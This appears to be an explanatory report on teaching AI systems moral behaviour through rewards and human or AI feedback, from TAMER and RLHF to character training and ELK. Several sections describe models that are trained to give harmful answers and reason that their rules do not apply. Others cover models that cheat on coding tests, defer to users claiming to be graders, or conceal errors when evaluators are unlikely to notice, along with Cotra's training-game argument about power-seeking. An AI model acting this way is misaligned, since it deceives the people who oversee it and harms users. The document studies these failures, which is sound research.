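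The difference between TAMER and COACH showed up when MacGlashan and colleagues trained a small wheeled robot. They used TAMER to train it to stay still whenever it saw a ball and to drive forward if it saw only a cylinder. They taught it to stay with a rapid burst of rewards, which added up to a large number. When they later showed it both objects, it correctly stayed and they rewarded it once, but it then drove forward. TAMER had treated the single reward as a much lower measurement of how good staying was, so its predicted reward for staying fell below the one for driving. Under COACH, any reward for staying makes staying more likely. The robot learned five behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes, though its trainer was a researcher who knew how the algorithm worked.

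In moral training, a manager might praise an assistant for hinting that a figure "may need checking" if it used to hide its errors, but criticise the same hint from an assistant that normally says exactly what went wrong. COACH is designed for trainers like her, whose feedback depends on how the assistant usually behaves. TAMER would average the two verdicts and learn that she doesn't much care about hints.

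### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

People find it hard to score a language model's answers consistently one at a time, so in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), evaluators usually see two answers and say which is better. Christiano and colleagues proposed the approach in 2017, and Ouyang and colleagues adapted it in 2022 to make language models follow instructions. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes the standard version in three stages.

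In the first stage, developers take a model already trained on a large body of text and train it further on good example answers to produce the starting model. In the second stage, the starting model writes pairs of answers to many prompts, and evaluators choose one from each pair. For the sales report, one answer might tell the manager that the total was too high and by how much, while the other says only that a new version is attached.

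Developers use these choices to train a *reward model*, a separate network that gives each answer a score r. The formula that connects scores to choices comes from Bradley and Terry, who published it in 1952. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, describes their assumption that each item has a hidden strength p and that a judge prefers item 1 to item 2 with probability p₁/(p₁ + p₂). Writing each strength as e^r gives

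P(answer 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

If the open admission scores 2 and the vague reply scores 1, the formula gives the admission a 73% chance of winning. The training penalty, or *loss*, for each comparison is the negative natural log of the probability the formula gave to the evaluator's choice. The loss is 0.31 if she chose the admission and 1.31 if she chose the vague reply. Developers adjust the network to minimize the total loss.

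Only differences between scores affect the result, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing. An evaluator who finds both answers dishonest still has to pick one, and the reward model learns which was better but not that both were bad. The formula also assumes that all the choices come from a single hidden reward function. If 73% of evaluators always prefer the admission and 27% always prefer the vague reply, the data look the same as if they came from a single evaluator who chose the admission 73% of the time.

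In the third stage, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) gives the objective as

J = average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π the current policy and π_ref the starting model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and β sets the price of moving. For a single answer, the penalty is β times the logarithm of how many times more likely the answer has become. If training has made an effusive apology 20 times as likely as it was, and β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × 3.0 = 0.3 points of reward. Without the penalty, the policy could drift towards strange text that the reward model happens to score highly.

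The objective has an exact solution, in which each answer's probability is proportional to π_ref(y | x) × e^(r/β). Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give the open admission and the vague reply, and the admission's reward is one point higher. With β = 1, the best policy gives the admission 2.7 times as often as the vague reply. With β = 0.1, it gives the admission about 22,000 times as often. Optimisation can therefore turn a 73% preference among evaluators into a near-certain choice by the agent. Real training usually stops well short of this solution but moves towards it.

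Developers have kept the basic design but changed how they carry out the last stage. For years the usual algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which often involves training an extra network to estimate how well the policy normally does on each prompt. *The Flip Side of RLHF* reports that recent systems often avoid this network by using group-based methods such as GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The language model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm compares each answer's score with the rest of the group. If four answers score 1, 2, 2 and 3, the algorithm makes the last more likely and the first less likely. As in COACH, the agent learns from how much better or worse it did than usual, but GRPO computes this comparison from the scores instead of relying on the trainer to make it.

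*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) describes direct preference optimisation (DPO) as a popular alternative. DPO has no separate reward model. It uses the exact solution in reverse, so an answer's score is β times the logarithm of how many times more likely that answer has become. Developers can then fit the language model directly to the evaluators' choices.

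### Replacing the human judge

People can compare only a limited number of answers in a day, so developers also use language models as judges. This is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. Developers give the judge a prompt, two answers and an instruction such as "Choose the reply that is more open about the mistake". They then train the reward model on the judge's choices as they would on a person's. If the judge assigns an 80% probability to the first answer being better, they can use 0.8 as the target instead of 1. They can also leave out the reward model and have the judge score each answer during training. An automated evaluator that scores outputs is called a grader.

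Anthropic published a well-known version, Constitutional AI, in 2022. Its researchers wrote a list of principles, had a language model criticise and rewrite its own answers using them, and then trained it on the rewritten answers. Next, a model compared pairs of answers against the principles, and its choices replaced human judgements about harmlessness. People still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness. The technique is now standard enough that the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers both RLAIF and Constitutional AI in its chapter on RLHF.

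AI feedback lets developers state a moral principle in words, which human comparisons alone do not. People write the instruction, but the agent learns from an AI judge's decisions about what counts as "open about the mistake" in each case. Developers have to assume that the judge applies the words as they would. A crowd of human evaluators will make many different mistakes, some of which cancel out, whereas a single AI judge may make the same mistake every time it rates the same kind of answer.

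### Where the evaluator model is

In the older methods, designers decided what the agent could represent about its trainer. A policy-shaping agent has one number for its trainer's reliability, and the learner of Loftin and colleagues has two more for how often she gives no feedback. TAMER learns its predictions from experience, but Knox and Stone chose what it predicts. In COACH, the assumption that feedback is relative is part of the update rule. These models of a person are crude, and the agent cannot extend them. For example, a policy-shaping agent could not learn that its trainer approves of concealed errors only because she doesn't check the totals, since it has no variable for what she checks.

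RLHF also uses a hand-coded assumption about people, the Bradley–Terry formula, and a learned predictor of their judgments, the reward model. But both belong to the training process. The agent is the language model, which receives scores and has no built-in component for representing the people behind them. However, it has already learned a lot about people from their writing, including how managers react to bad news and which mistakes auditors tend to miss. If this knowledge helps it produce answers that score well, training can make it rely on it more.

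Any evaluator model in such an agent is therefore learned, and nobody specified its form. The RLHF objective neither requires nor excludes one, because it depends only on the answers' scores and probabilities. A designer who thinks a policy-shaping agent relies too heavily on its trainer's feedback can lower C in the program. With a language model, researchers first have to find out whether it represents its evaluators, and then whether that representation affects what it does.

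## Has moral behaviour been trained this way?

Researchers have used rewards to train agents to spare bystanders, help others and refuse harmful requests. The reward signal usually comes from a substitute for a person who watches the agent and judges each act, such as records of what people do, ratings collected in advance, a simulated caregiver, or a language model that applies written principles. These signals change behaviour quite easily, but it is harder to tell what the agents learned, and later rewards can undo much of what they learned.

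### Rewards for acting as people do

Wu and Lin wanted to spare designers from listing every ethical situation a robot might meet. The designer of a shopping robot would reward it only for shopping, and the robot would learn to help a lost child from records of ordinary human behaviour. Wu and Lin call this *ethics shaping*. The method uses records of what people do rather than their approval of the robot, and it assumes that most people behave ethically whatever they are trying to achieve.

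The records provide an estimate of how likely people are to take each action in a given state. The agent loses reward for taking an action that people almost never take if it is more likely than they are to take it. It gains reward for taking an action that people nearly always take if it is less likely than they are to take it. Otherwise its reward stays the same. The size of the adjustment is a constant times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which RLHF also uses to keep a model close to its starting point.

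Suppose a robot is equally likely to walk over a baby or around it, while people walk over it 5% of the time and around it 95% of the time. The divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.05) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.95), or about 0.83. With a constant of 10, the robot gets a penalty of 8.3 for walking over the baby and a reward of 8.3 for going around it. Both shrink to zero as the robot's probabilities approach people's.

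In the first test, a robot crossed a 10-by-10 grid to fetch some milk. Sixteen babies were in the way, five of them crying. The robot earned 20 for the milk and lost 1 for every other step, so 48,620 routes were equally good, including many that went over babies. With ethics shaping, it crossed fewer quiet babies and comforted more crying ones, and it took little longer to learn the task. It comforted more babies than the simulated people did because it could plan a route past several crying babies, while they helped one only when they happened to be next to it. In two driving tasks, ethics shaping made a car hit fewer injured cats and pick up more confused elderly people from the road, with little change in the number of collisions.

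Programs generated the "human" behaviour in all three tasks. For the milk task, Wu and Lin generated random walks that followed the ethical rules 95% of the time, so the records contained exactly the norms they hoped the robot would learn. Real records would also contain habits that have nothing to do with ethics. Because the method rewards common behaviour and penalises rare behaviour, it would penalise a harmless but unusual route and reward a wrong that nearly everyone commits.

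### Morality ratings as the reward

People can also say directly which actions they think are right. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) collected human ratings of short descriptions of actions on ten aspects of human values, including ethics, honesty and fairness. They used the ratings as rewards in a *multi-armed bandit*, a task in which each choice is rewarded immediately and doesn't affect later choices. In each of 1,000 rounds, an agent chose one of 10 actions offered from a set of 50 and received a reward close to that action's morality score. Actions that scored below 50 counted as bad.

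Wynn and colleagues wanted agents to learn people's values without doing much harm on the way. A robot penalised by its owner for stealing sweets should avoid other kinds of theft without having to try them. This works only if the robot groups actions much as people do. The researchers therefore gave each agent a fixed table of how similar the actions were to one another, taken from one of several language models, so the agent had to learn only each action's score. Agents whose tables were closer to people's similarity judgements learned faster, chose fewer bad actions and did better with actions they had not seen before.

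A simplified case from the paper's theory shows why. Say an agent has tried two actions that each scored −2, with a similarity of 0.5 to each other. A new action has similarity c to both of them. The agent's predicted score for it is

c × (−2 − 2) / (1 + 0.5)

A person might put c at 0.6, which gives −1.6. An agent that puts it at 0.2 predicts only −0.53, so it is more likely to try the action and learn from the bad result.

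The agents in this task learned how people rate descriptions. Learning honesty, for example, meant learning how people rate an action's honesty. A description already tells the rater what happened, so an agent cannot raise its score by hiding anything. In the sales report case, however, the assistant's evaluator may never find out about the error.

### When the caregiver leaves

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent has no incentive to keep behaving as it was trained to once its trainer stops giving rewards. *Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) describes an agent that learns to predict its caregiver's rewards while she is present, then uses those predictions as its reward when she is gone.

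The agent moved around a five-by-five grid that contained a green square and three obstacles, all placed at random. Each step forward carried a penalty of 0.045, turning carried no penalty, and a simulated caregiver gave the agent a reward of 0.4 when it reached the green square. A four-step route therefore brought a net reward of 0.22, ignoring discounting. The caregiver left after 6,000 of 12,000 episodes. From then on, steps were still penalised but reaching the green square brought no reward, so an ordinary agent did best by staying where it was. The number of goals it reached soon fell to zero.

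Rong and Kleiman-Weiner then added a second neural network, the *internalised social reward* model. The agent stored the caregiver's rewards during the first half of training, and the network learned from them to predict the reward for any action in any state. The agent's reward at each step was

U = Rₑ + P × Rₛ + (1 − P) × Rᵢ

Rₑ is the reward from the environment (here, a penalty for walking), Rₛ is the caregiver's reward and Rᵢ is the network's prediction of the caregiver's reward. P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 when she is absent, so the prediction replaces her reward as soon as she leaves. With this addition, the agent kept reaching the green square as often as an agent whose caregiver had stayed.

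The predictions also helped the agent learn in new places. The researchers trained agents on grids with one obstacle, removed the caregiver, and moved the agents to grids with five. Agents that kept learning from their internal rewards did significantly better than agents that stopped learning when the caregiver left. They did nearly as well as agents that still received the caregiver's real rewards, and the difference was not statistically significant over ten runs. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that this is because the network only has to recognise that an action deserves a reward, which is easier than the policy's task of working out a whole route, so an agent that can still recognise the goal can learn a new way to reach it.

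In a version closer to moral behaviour, the caregiver rewarded the agent when a second player reached the green square. A boulder blocked that player's path, and only the agent could move it. After 2,400 episodes, the caregiver left. The ordinary agent stopped helping, while the agent with internal rewards kept moving the boulder, even on grids it had not seen.

Internalisation failed when the network had seen too few of the caregiver's rewards. Trained on a twelfth of the data, it predicted rewards for some movements that led nowhere, and the agent learned to walk in loops to collect them. This resembles the virtual dogs that walked back and forth for praise, except that here the fault was in the learner's copy of the feedback rather than in the feedback itself. The agent's internal reward rose while the number of goals it reached fell, so someone watching only the internal reward would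 have thought the agent was improving.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that an agent could also internalise the wrong thing because of when it is rewarded. Their caregiver gave the reward when the other player arrived, but a real parent would probably praise the child for moving the boulder, since the child's part is then done. An agent praised at that point would learn that moving boulders is good in itself. To avoid this, it would have to work out whether the caregiver approved of the act for its own sake or for what it made possible.

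The experiment shows that approval can have lasting effects on an agent built to copy it. The designers wrote the switch from real to predicted rewards into the formula, so the experiment doesn't show that agents start to reward themselves without being built to. Like a TAMER agent, this agent would also copy its trainer's mistakes, though the caregiver here was a program that never made any.

### Stating the principle or the reason

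A designer who can state a moral principle can write it into the reward, which keeps an evaluator's mistakes and moods out of the training. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tried this with Gemma2-2b-it, a small language model from Google. The model repeatedly played the prisoner's dilemma against a program that copied the model's previous move. Two players who cooperate get 3 points each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, that player gets 4 and the other gets nothing. The researchers gave the two actions neutral labels so that the model would be less likely to rely on what it had read about the game.

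They compared several rewards:

- **Selfish:** the model's own points.
- **Duty-based** (deontological): −3 for defecting against a player who has just cooperated, and 0 otherwise.
- **Welfare-based** (utilitarian): both players' points added together.

With the selfish reward, the model learned to defect. With the duty-based reward, it learned almost never to defect against a cooperator, and with the welfare-based reward, it learned to cooperate. Models first trained to be selfish for 500 episodes largely stopped behaving selfishly after 500 episodes with either moral reward.

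Tennant and colleagues then tested the models on four other games with new labels for the actions. The model trained on duty still almost never defected against a cooperator. The model trained on welfare cooperated in every game, including one in which the highest total sometimes required defecting. In the training game, cooperating always gave the higher total, with 6 instead of 4 against a cooperator and 4 instead of 2 against a defector. "Always cooperate" and "do whatever gives the highest total" therefore earned the same reward at every step of training, and the model seems to have learned the simpler rule. So even when the reward matches the principle exactly, an agent can learn a different rule that fits the same training cases.

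Explicit rewards also apply in fewer situations than human approval does. Someone has to define the principle for each environment, and the welfare-based reward requires knowing what everyone gained. A human evaluator can judge a conversation about a sales report, for example, without specified payoffs.

*Acting for the Right Reasons* proposes a system in which a moral judge gives reasons as well as verdicts. When the agent does something wrong, the judge names the reason that should have decided the case, and the system uses it to revise the rules behind its filter for impermissible actions. In the sales report example, if the judge only disapproved of the vague reply, the agent might conclude that it lacked an apology or was too short. If the judge adds "because the manager still believes the wrong total", the agent has much less to guess. Turing wanted his "unemotional" channels for much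 the same purpose. The judge must still notice the problem and identify the right reason, and the system can only use reasons it can represent.

### Harmlessness and honesty in language models

Most of the recent work on language models combines written principles with rewards. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model that OpenAI had safety-trained before release, in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. The original model gave no harmful answers to 313 requests from StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful questions. When the researchers disguised the same requests as maths problems, it gave seriously harmful answers to 8%.

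The researchers trained the model further on a short constitution, a document that sets out how a model should behave. Three of its five rules were to avoid harm, to be honest and never to game an evaluation. The other two were to prefer certain cheeses and to favour America. The model did not already do either, so the researchers could easily check whether it had learned the constitution. They trained it first on about 13,000 invented documents that described an assistant with these rules, then on example answers that followed the rules, and finally on rewards from another language model that judged its answers against the constitution. Khursheed and colleagues call the whole process *character training*.

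Character training worked well on some measures. The models nearly always chose the listed cheeses and American companies, and they gave harmful answers to at most 1.4% of the disguised requests. They also gamed the scoring less often in simple writing tasks where they were told how they would be graded. But a model trained on a constitution without the rule against harm gave just as few harmful answers to the disguised requests, so that rule does not explain the improvement.

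The results for honesty were weaker. The researchers measured lying with MASK, which pressures a model to say something it believes is false. Lying fell after the first two stages, but after the judge's rewards it rose back close to its original level, reaching about 18% in two of the models. Conduct in simulated office work did not improve either. In a test that gives a model the chance to leak documents, blackmail someone or let someone die, the original model took a harmful action in 2.4% of trials. The three character-trained models did so in 3.7%, 6.5% and 9.6%, and the two larger increases were statistically reliable. No model blackmailed anyone.

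Khursheed and colleagues review other studies from 2025 and 2026, which found different results on how long the effects of such training last. In one, the effects of training on a constitution persisted through later training for harmlessness. In another, the effects of training against scheming weakened only slightly when the developers later trained the model's capabilities. In other work, some of the gains from similar training disappeared during later training, and a small amount of conflicting data was enough to erase them. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that good behaviour may have lasted in some studies because nothing in the later training rewarded the opposite.

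### Rewarding a model for breaking its rules

Khursheed and colleagues tested this by directly rewarding the opposite. Developers can also reward it by accident, for instance when a solution that cheats passes a coding task's tests. The researchers think such training may have contributed to recent incidents in which models broke rules they knew, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on the servers of the AI company Hugging Face.

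In the main experiment, a judge rewarded the model for answering harmful requests in full when they were disguised as maths problems. The model lost reward for answering the same requests when they were written in plain words. The table gives the share of new disguised requests that received seriously harmful answers.

| Model | Before | After 60 steps | After 120 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original gpt-oss-20b | 8% | 82% | 92% |
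| Character-trained models | at most 1.4% | 60% | 85–91% |
| Character-trained models, with the constitution still rewarded on other prompts | at most 1.4% | 16–32% | 57–73% |

Character training slowed the change but did not prevent it. The change was slower still when the researchers kept rewarding some of the models for following the constitution on all the other prompts, but most of the disguised requests still got harmful answers in the end. The model whose constitution had no rule against harm resisted about as well as the others, which suggests that the delay came from character training in general rather than a commitment to avoiding harm.

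The models differed more in how they reasoned. In 92% of their harmful answers after 120 steps, the character-trained models first argued in their chain of thought that their rules didn't apply. The original model did so in 34% of its harmful answers, and often worked through the request as an ordinary maths problem. One model decided that a shiv, an improvised knife, was only a small weapon. Others reasoned that a crime was acceptable because it was not violent. Researchers call this *motivated reasoning*, which means arguing for a conclusion the model is already inclined to reach.

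Character-trained models bring up their rules more often, but that doesn't fully explain the gap. They called the request harmful or discussed whether to answer it in about 86% of these cases, compared with 24% for the original model. In the cases where the question came up, the character-trained models reinterpreted a rule so that it didn't cover the request about 72% of the time, compared with 25% for the original model. Nobody rewarded them for these arguments, because the judges saw only the final answers.

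The character-trained models had clearly not forgotten their rules. Reminding them of the constitution reduced harmful answers a little, but most of the effect of the new rewards remained. One interpretation is that character training taught them to consult the rules before answering, and the new rewards then taught them which conclusion to reach. It would be unfair to infer that they never had the intended value, because training changes the network itself, and perhaps any value would be lost if rewards worked against it for long enough. The results do show that a model can keep citing a rule after the rule has stopped determining its behaviour.

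The researchers also tested whether explaining the rules helps. One constitution gave no reasons, another told the model to obey the rules because they were in its constitution, and a third derived all of them from America's interests. When asked why they preferred a company or a cheese, the models gave the explanations they had been taught. But the explanations made little difference to how often the models answered harmful requests after training with the new rewards, or to how they justified doing so. Earlier work had found that explaining the values behind rules makes models less likely to misuse the rules. Loyalty to America is an odd basis for a rule against harm, so a better reason might have worked better. The reasons were also general and given in advance, while the judge in *Acting for the Right Reasons* gives a reason in response to a particular mistake.

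In a second experiment, researchers rewarded models in coding environments where they could cheat. They then gave the models programming tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so only a cheating solution could pass. On one set of tasks, the original model's cheating rose from 3% to 38%. Two character-trained models also learned to cheat, one in 52% of cases and the other in 13%, though results varied a lot between repeat runs. Adding questions about the constitution to the training, including some about not gaming a metric, did not reduce cheating on these tasks. The character training held up better on the simple writing tasks, which were unlike the environments that rewarded cheating. The character-trained models still gamed those tasks about half as often as the original model.

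These results all come from one fairly small model, with a single round of character training for each constitution. The rewards for harmful answers were deliberately artificial, and half the prompts in each step were disguised as maths. A developer is unlikely to set up training this way by mistake. The coding experiment is closer to what could happen in practice.

### Users who claim to be graders

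In a further test, Khursheed and colleagues replaced the maths disguise with a claim about the user. Before making a request, the user said that he was one of the people who graded the model in training, that he gave low scores to cautious answers, and that the model should keep the conversation secret. They tested only the original gpt-oss-20b, in a single training run. At first it gave no harmful answers, with or without the claim. The researchers then rewarded it for answering harmful requests that came with the claim, and penalised it for answering harmful requests without it.

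After 150 steps, the model gave harmful answers to 96% of requests that came with the claim and to under 1% of those without it. For 94% of the harmful answers, it wrote in its chain of thought that the grader's preference for full answers was a reason to comply. For 22%, it noted that the conversation might be a test. The effect carried over to a paraphrase without the original key words, and less strongly to versions in which the user denied being a grader, so the model had learned something more general than the exact wording.

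The model's stated reason for complying was a belief about what its evaluator wanted. But the researchers had rewarded it for complying in these same conversations, so the test doesn't show that ordinary training produces the same behaviour. The maths disguise worked nearly as well without any mention of a grader. The model may also have learned to comply whenever a conversation included a claim about the grader, and to give the obvious explanation for doing so. Still, one short training run made the model cite a grader's wishes as its reason for doing something it had previously refused to do.

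### Whose approval?

People disagree about what is moral, which is a more general objection to teaching morality by approval. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner note that some people give their family's welfare much more weight than other people's, while others try to be impartial. Tennant and colleagues add that the raters who supply feedback for language models may not represent the population. Pooling the raters' answers can also hide their disagreement, as happens in policy shaping and under the Bradley–Terry formula.

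One reply is to teach only norms that nearly everyone accepts. Wu and Lin restrict ethics shaping to such norms, like helping the injured, and expect them to become clearer as the records grow. That may be enough for a robot that fetches milk, but it doesn't help with a white lie, or with whether an assistant should report its user's tax fraud.

Another option is to let each person teach their own agent. Wynn and colleagues designed their task with this in mind, and it would be practical if agents could learn quickly from a few ratings. But an agent's conduct also affects people who didn't help train it. For example, a business owner may be happy for an assistant to mislead customers.

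Developers can also make the choice of values explicit. Tennant and colleagues suggest training one agent on a combination of rewards that represent different moral views, though someone then has to decide how much each view counts. People can read a written constitution and object to it, which they cannot do with thousands of separate ratings, but writing the values down doesn't make the choice of values any fairer. Khursheed and colleagues taught their models to favour America as easily as to prefer certain cheeses, and they note that the same method could make a model favour any country.

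These replies do not resolve the disagreement, but any way of teaching morality has to choose whose morality to teach, so the objection is not specific to approval. But disagreement does affect what an agent can gain by modelling its evaluators. Suppose half the evaluators approve of white lies and half disapprove. An agent that always tells white lies, or never does, will please half of them. An agent that correctly guesses the evaluator's view from the conversation 80% of the time will please 80%.

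## Why can the same rewards teach different things?

Two agents can do the same things in training for different reasons and earn the same reward, although they would act differently elsewhere. Evaluators also make mistakes, so they sometimes reward the behaviour they want to discourage more than the behaviour they want to teach. Both problems can affect the assistant that put a wrong figure in its sales report, and a short calculation shows how they differ.

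### What admitting the error earns

Suppose approval is worth +1 and disapproval −1. When the assistant admits its error, evaluators approve 80% of the time. The other 20% of the time, they may be annoyed that there was an error at all. On average, an admission earns

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6

When the assistant conceals the error, evaluators approve unless they detect it. If d is the probability that they do, concealment earns

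(1 − d) × 1 + d × (−1) = 1 − 2d

Concealment therefore earns more reward than honesty only when d is below 0.2, the share of honest admissions that evaluators disapprove of. If they disapproved of only 5%, an admission would earn 0.9, and concealment would earn more only when d was below 0.05. When evaluators disapprove of honest admissions more often, concealment is better rewarded than honesty in more cases, even if the evaluators are just as good at finding errors.

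The table gives the average reward for three ways of behaving.

| What the assistant does | Errors easy to find (d = 0.9) | Errors hard to find (d = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Always admits | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Always conceals | −0.8 | 0.9 |
| Predicts the verdict and does whatever earns more | 0.6 | 0.9 |

### Underdetermination and faulty reward

If d is 0.9 in every training case, the honest assistant and the one that predicts its evaluators both admit every error and earn 0.6. This is *underdetermination*, meaning that the evidence fits more than one explanation. A thousand more cases of the same kind would not distinguish the two assistants, because they would earn the same in all of them. Similarly, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, point out that a language model that follows its grader's preferences and one that follows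 its developers' intentions behave identically whenever those preferences and intentions agree.

If some training cases have a d of 0.05, the reward itself is faulty. An assistant that usually admits these errors averages a reward of 0.6. When it conceals one, it averages 0.9, which is 0.3 more than usual, so the training algorithm makes concealment more likely in similar cases. With enough training, the assistant will conceal nearly every error of that kind. This can start only if the assistant sometimes tries concealment in training, because otherwise it never earns the extra 0.3.

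A few hard-to-find errors are enough to reward selective concealment. If they make up 10% of cases, an assistant that always admits its errors earns 0.6 on average, one that always conceals them earns −0.63, and one that conceals only the hard-to-find errors earns 0.63. An assistant that could not tell the two kinds of error apart would do better by admitting everything, unless more than 82% of the errors were hard to find. The faulty rewards in this example therefore teach the assistant to lie only when it is unlikely to get caught.

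If evaluators never read footnotes, an assistant could learn to conceal errors there without having any model of the evaluators. An assistant that did model them would behave differently only if the evaluators' habits changed and it found out.

The two problems need different remedies, which can conflict. To fix underdetermination, developers need cases in which an honest assistant would act differently from one that predicts its evaluators. These are the cases in which the assistant expects evaluators to miss an error. If they do miss it, training on these cases rewards concealment and makes the problem worse. Developers can avoid this by planting errors that the assistant thinks they don't know about, but a capable assistant may recognise the planted errors. Højmark and colleagues doubt that simply adding more varied cases will remove the habit of following a grader, because a model that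 predicts the grader correctly will score well on those too.

The surface-cue assistant has learned to write "I made a mistake, and I'm sorry for the confusion", but it leaves the wrong figure in the file. Evaluators who read only the message would approve of this as often as they approve of a real admission, so it would earn the same 0.6. If evaluators instead notice the uncorrected figure 90% of the time and always disapprove when they do, it would earn −0.84, and training would soon remove the habit. Like the honest assistant, it does not consider whether anyone will check. It also needs to know much less than the other two assistants, because it can apologise without knowing which figure was wrong.

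### A dispute about smiles

Researchers argued about this problem long before anyone trained a chat assistant on human feedback. In 2001, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed giving superintelligent machines a basic concern for human happiness. A simpler machine would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. More powerful machines would then use its judgements as their built-in values and learn whatever behaviour made people happy.

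Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, objected that a machine trained to value smiles might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard replied that this assumed a very poor version of his idea. He argued that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, they could also build a recogniser that reads expressions better than people do, and people can easily tell a molecular smiley from a happy person.

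Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that the training examples do not determine which category a recogniser learns. If every positive example is a real person smiling, "happy people" and "things shaped like a smile" both fit, and the recogniser may learn either. Its designers will not find out which until it is given something that fits only one of them.

Hibbard had a point about the smileys, because once someone has thought of them, they are easy to add to the training examples as things that don't count. But his reply does not help with examples nobody has thought of, or with faulty reward. A manager who has not found the wrong total really is pleased with the report, and a perfect reader of faces would record that correctly, so better recognition of approval does not raise d.

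### The human simulator

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) studied the same ambiguity in a system that answers questions. They imagine an AI that operates a vault with a diamond in it. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a series of actions, and people choose the actions whose predicted video looks best. But the video would also look fine if a thief took the diamond and tampered with the camera.

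The predictor must represent the tampering in some form to forecast that video correctly. The researchers therefore add a *reporter*, which uses the predictor's internal information to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on situations simple enough that people can be sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer honestly when people can't tell what happened.

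The training could produce either of two reporters. A *direct translator* puts what the predictor represents about the diamond into human terms. For example, the predictor might represent what is at every point in space, and the translator would turn this into "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, and gives that as its answer. Both reporters match every training answer if the people who supply the answers never make a mistake. Otherwise, the human simulator fits the data better because it reproduces their mistakes.

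Suppose developers train such a reporter for the sales assistant and ask it whether the total is correct. A direct translator would say no, but a human simulator would say yes if a reviewer looking at the file would find nothing wrong. The human simulator therefore wouldn't reveal the errors that reviewers miss.

*ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, a blog post for general readers, says that an AI trained on flawless answers would choose between telling the truth and saying what people believe "for inscrutable AI reasons, or just flip a coin". The rewards indeed don't favour either behaviour, but the outcome need not be random. The network's existing representations and the training algorithm's biases could make one much more likely than the other, though nobody knows in advance which one.

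The Alignment Research Center invited proposals for penalising the human simulator. Some added tasks in which a system has to predict what people will say, assuming that a simulator's workings would make it detectable there. The Center's *ELK prize results* describes a counterexample, a disguised simulator that performs badly on the added tasks but still simulates people when it answers questions.

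These counterexamples are deliberately pessimistic. Christiano and colleagues treat research as a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" tries to describe a plausible case in which it fails, without having to show that the case is likely. The human simulator counterexample therefore shows that good answers in training don't guarantee an honest reporter, but not that training usually produces a dishonest one.

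### Why capable agents might model their evaluators

Cotra argues in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022) that once agents become capable enough, training will favour predicting the evaluators. She imagines a company that uses human feedback and automatic scores to train a single model on many tasks, from programming to business advice. She expects the model to "play the training game" by making its behaviour look as desirable as possible to its evaluators, while knowingly ignoring what they want whenever that earns more reward. She wrote the essay to argue that such a model might eventually try to take power from people, but her claim about the training game can be judged separately.

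One reason is that predicting what evaluators will reward works for many tasks. Writing clear comments pleases code reviewers, and apologising pleases people who read corrections, but neither habit helps much with the other task. An agent that predicts what its evaluators will reward can use that strategy for both tasks, and for tasks it has never seen. In the *Appendices* to her essay, Cotra argues that the advantage of this strategy grows with the number of unfamiliar situations in training.

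This affects a standard remedy for surface cues, which is to vary them in training. In one experiment she cites, an agent learned to collect a gem in a maze. The gem was always yellow in training, and when the agent was later given a choice, it went for yellow objects instead of gems. Training with gems of many colours would probably have prevented this. Varying the evaluators, for example by having both Democrats and Republicans judge the answers, would stop an agent from relying on one group's prejudices, but it would also reward the agent for working out which kind of person was judging it.

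A rule of honesty, such as not leaving people with false beliefs, also applies to many tasks, including sales reports, medical advice and code reviews, although it does not tell an agent how to write good code. The argument from generality therefore gives a reason to expect an agent to model its evaluator rather than learn a long list of cues, but less reason to expect it to use that model to decide whether to be honest.

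A language model already has much of the knowledge it needs to predict evaluators, and feedback adds information about what they notice. Developers also have reasons to tell a model that it is an AI in training, because knowing this makes it a better assistant. When Cotra wrote, GPT-3 was a familiar example, and she thought it had only superficial knowledge of its own situation. She expected later models to understand their training about as well as the engineers who designed it. She compared such a model to a student who knows how a professor's politics affect grades.

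Cotra's argument also depends on evaluators' errors. An agent could do little with random errors, but many follow a pattern. Her example is a model trained by the Catholic Church in the 1400s, which would earn more by hiding that the Earth goes around the Sun than by reporting it. The sales assistant example shows how an agent can benefit from such a pattern. If evaluators detect every kind of mistake the assistant makes with a probability of 0.3, concealing a mistake earns 0.4, which is less than admitting it. If they instead detect half of the mistakes with a probability of 0.55 and the other half with a probability of 0.05, the average detection rate is still 30%. But an assistant that knows which half is which can admit the mistakes that are easy to detect and conceal the others, for an average of 0.75.

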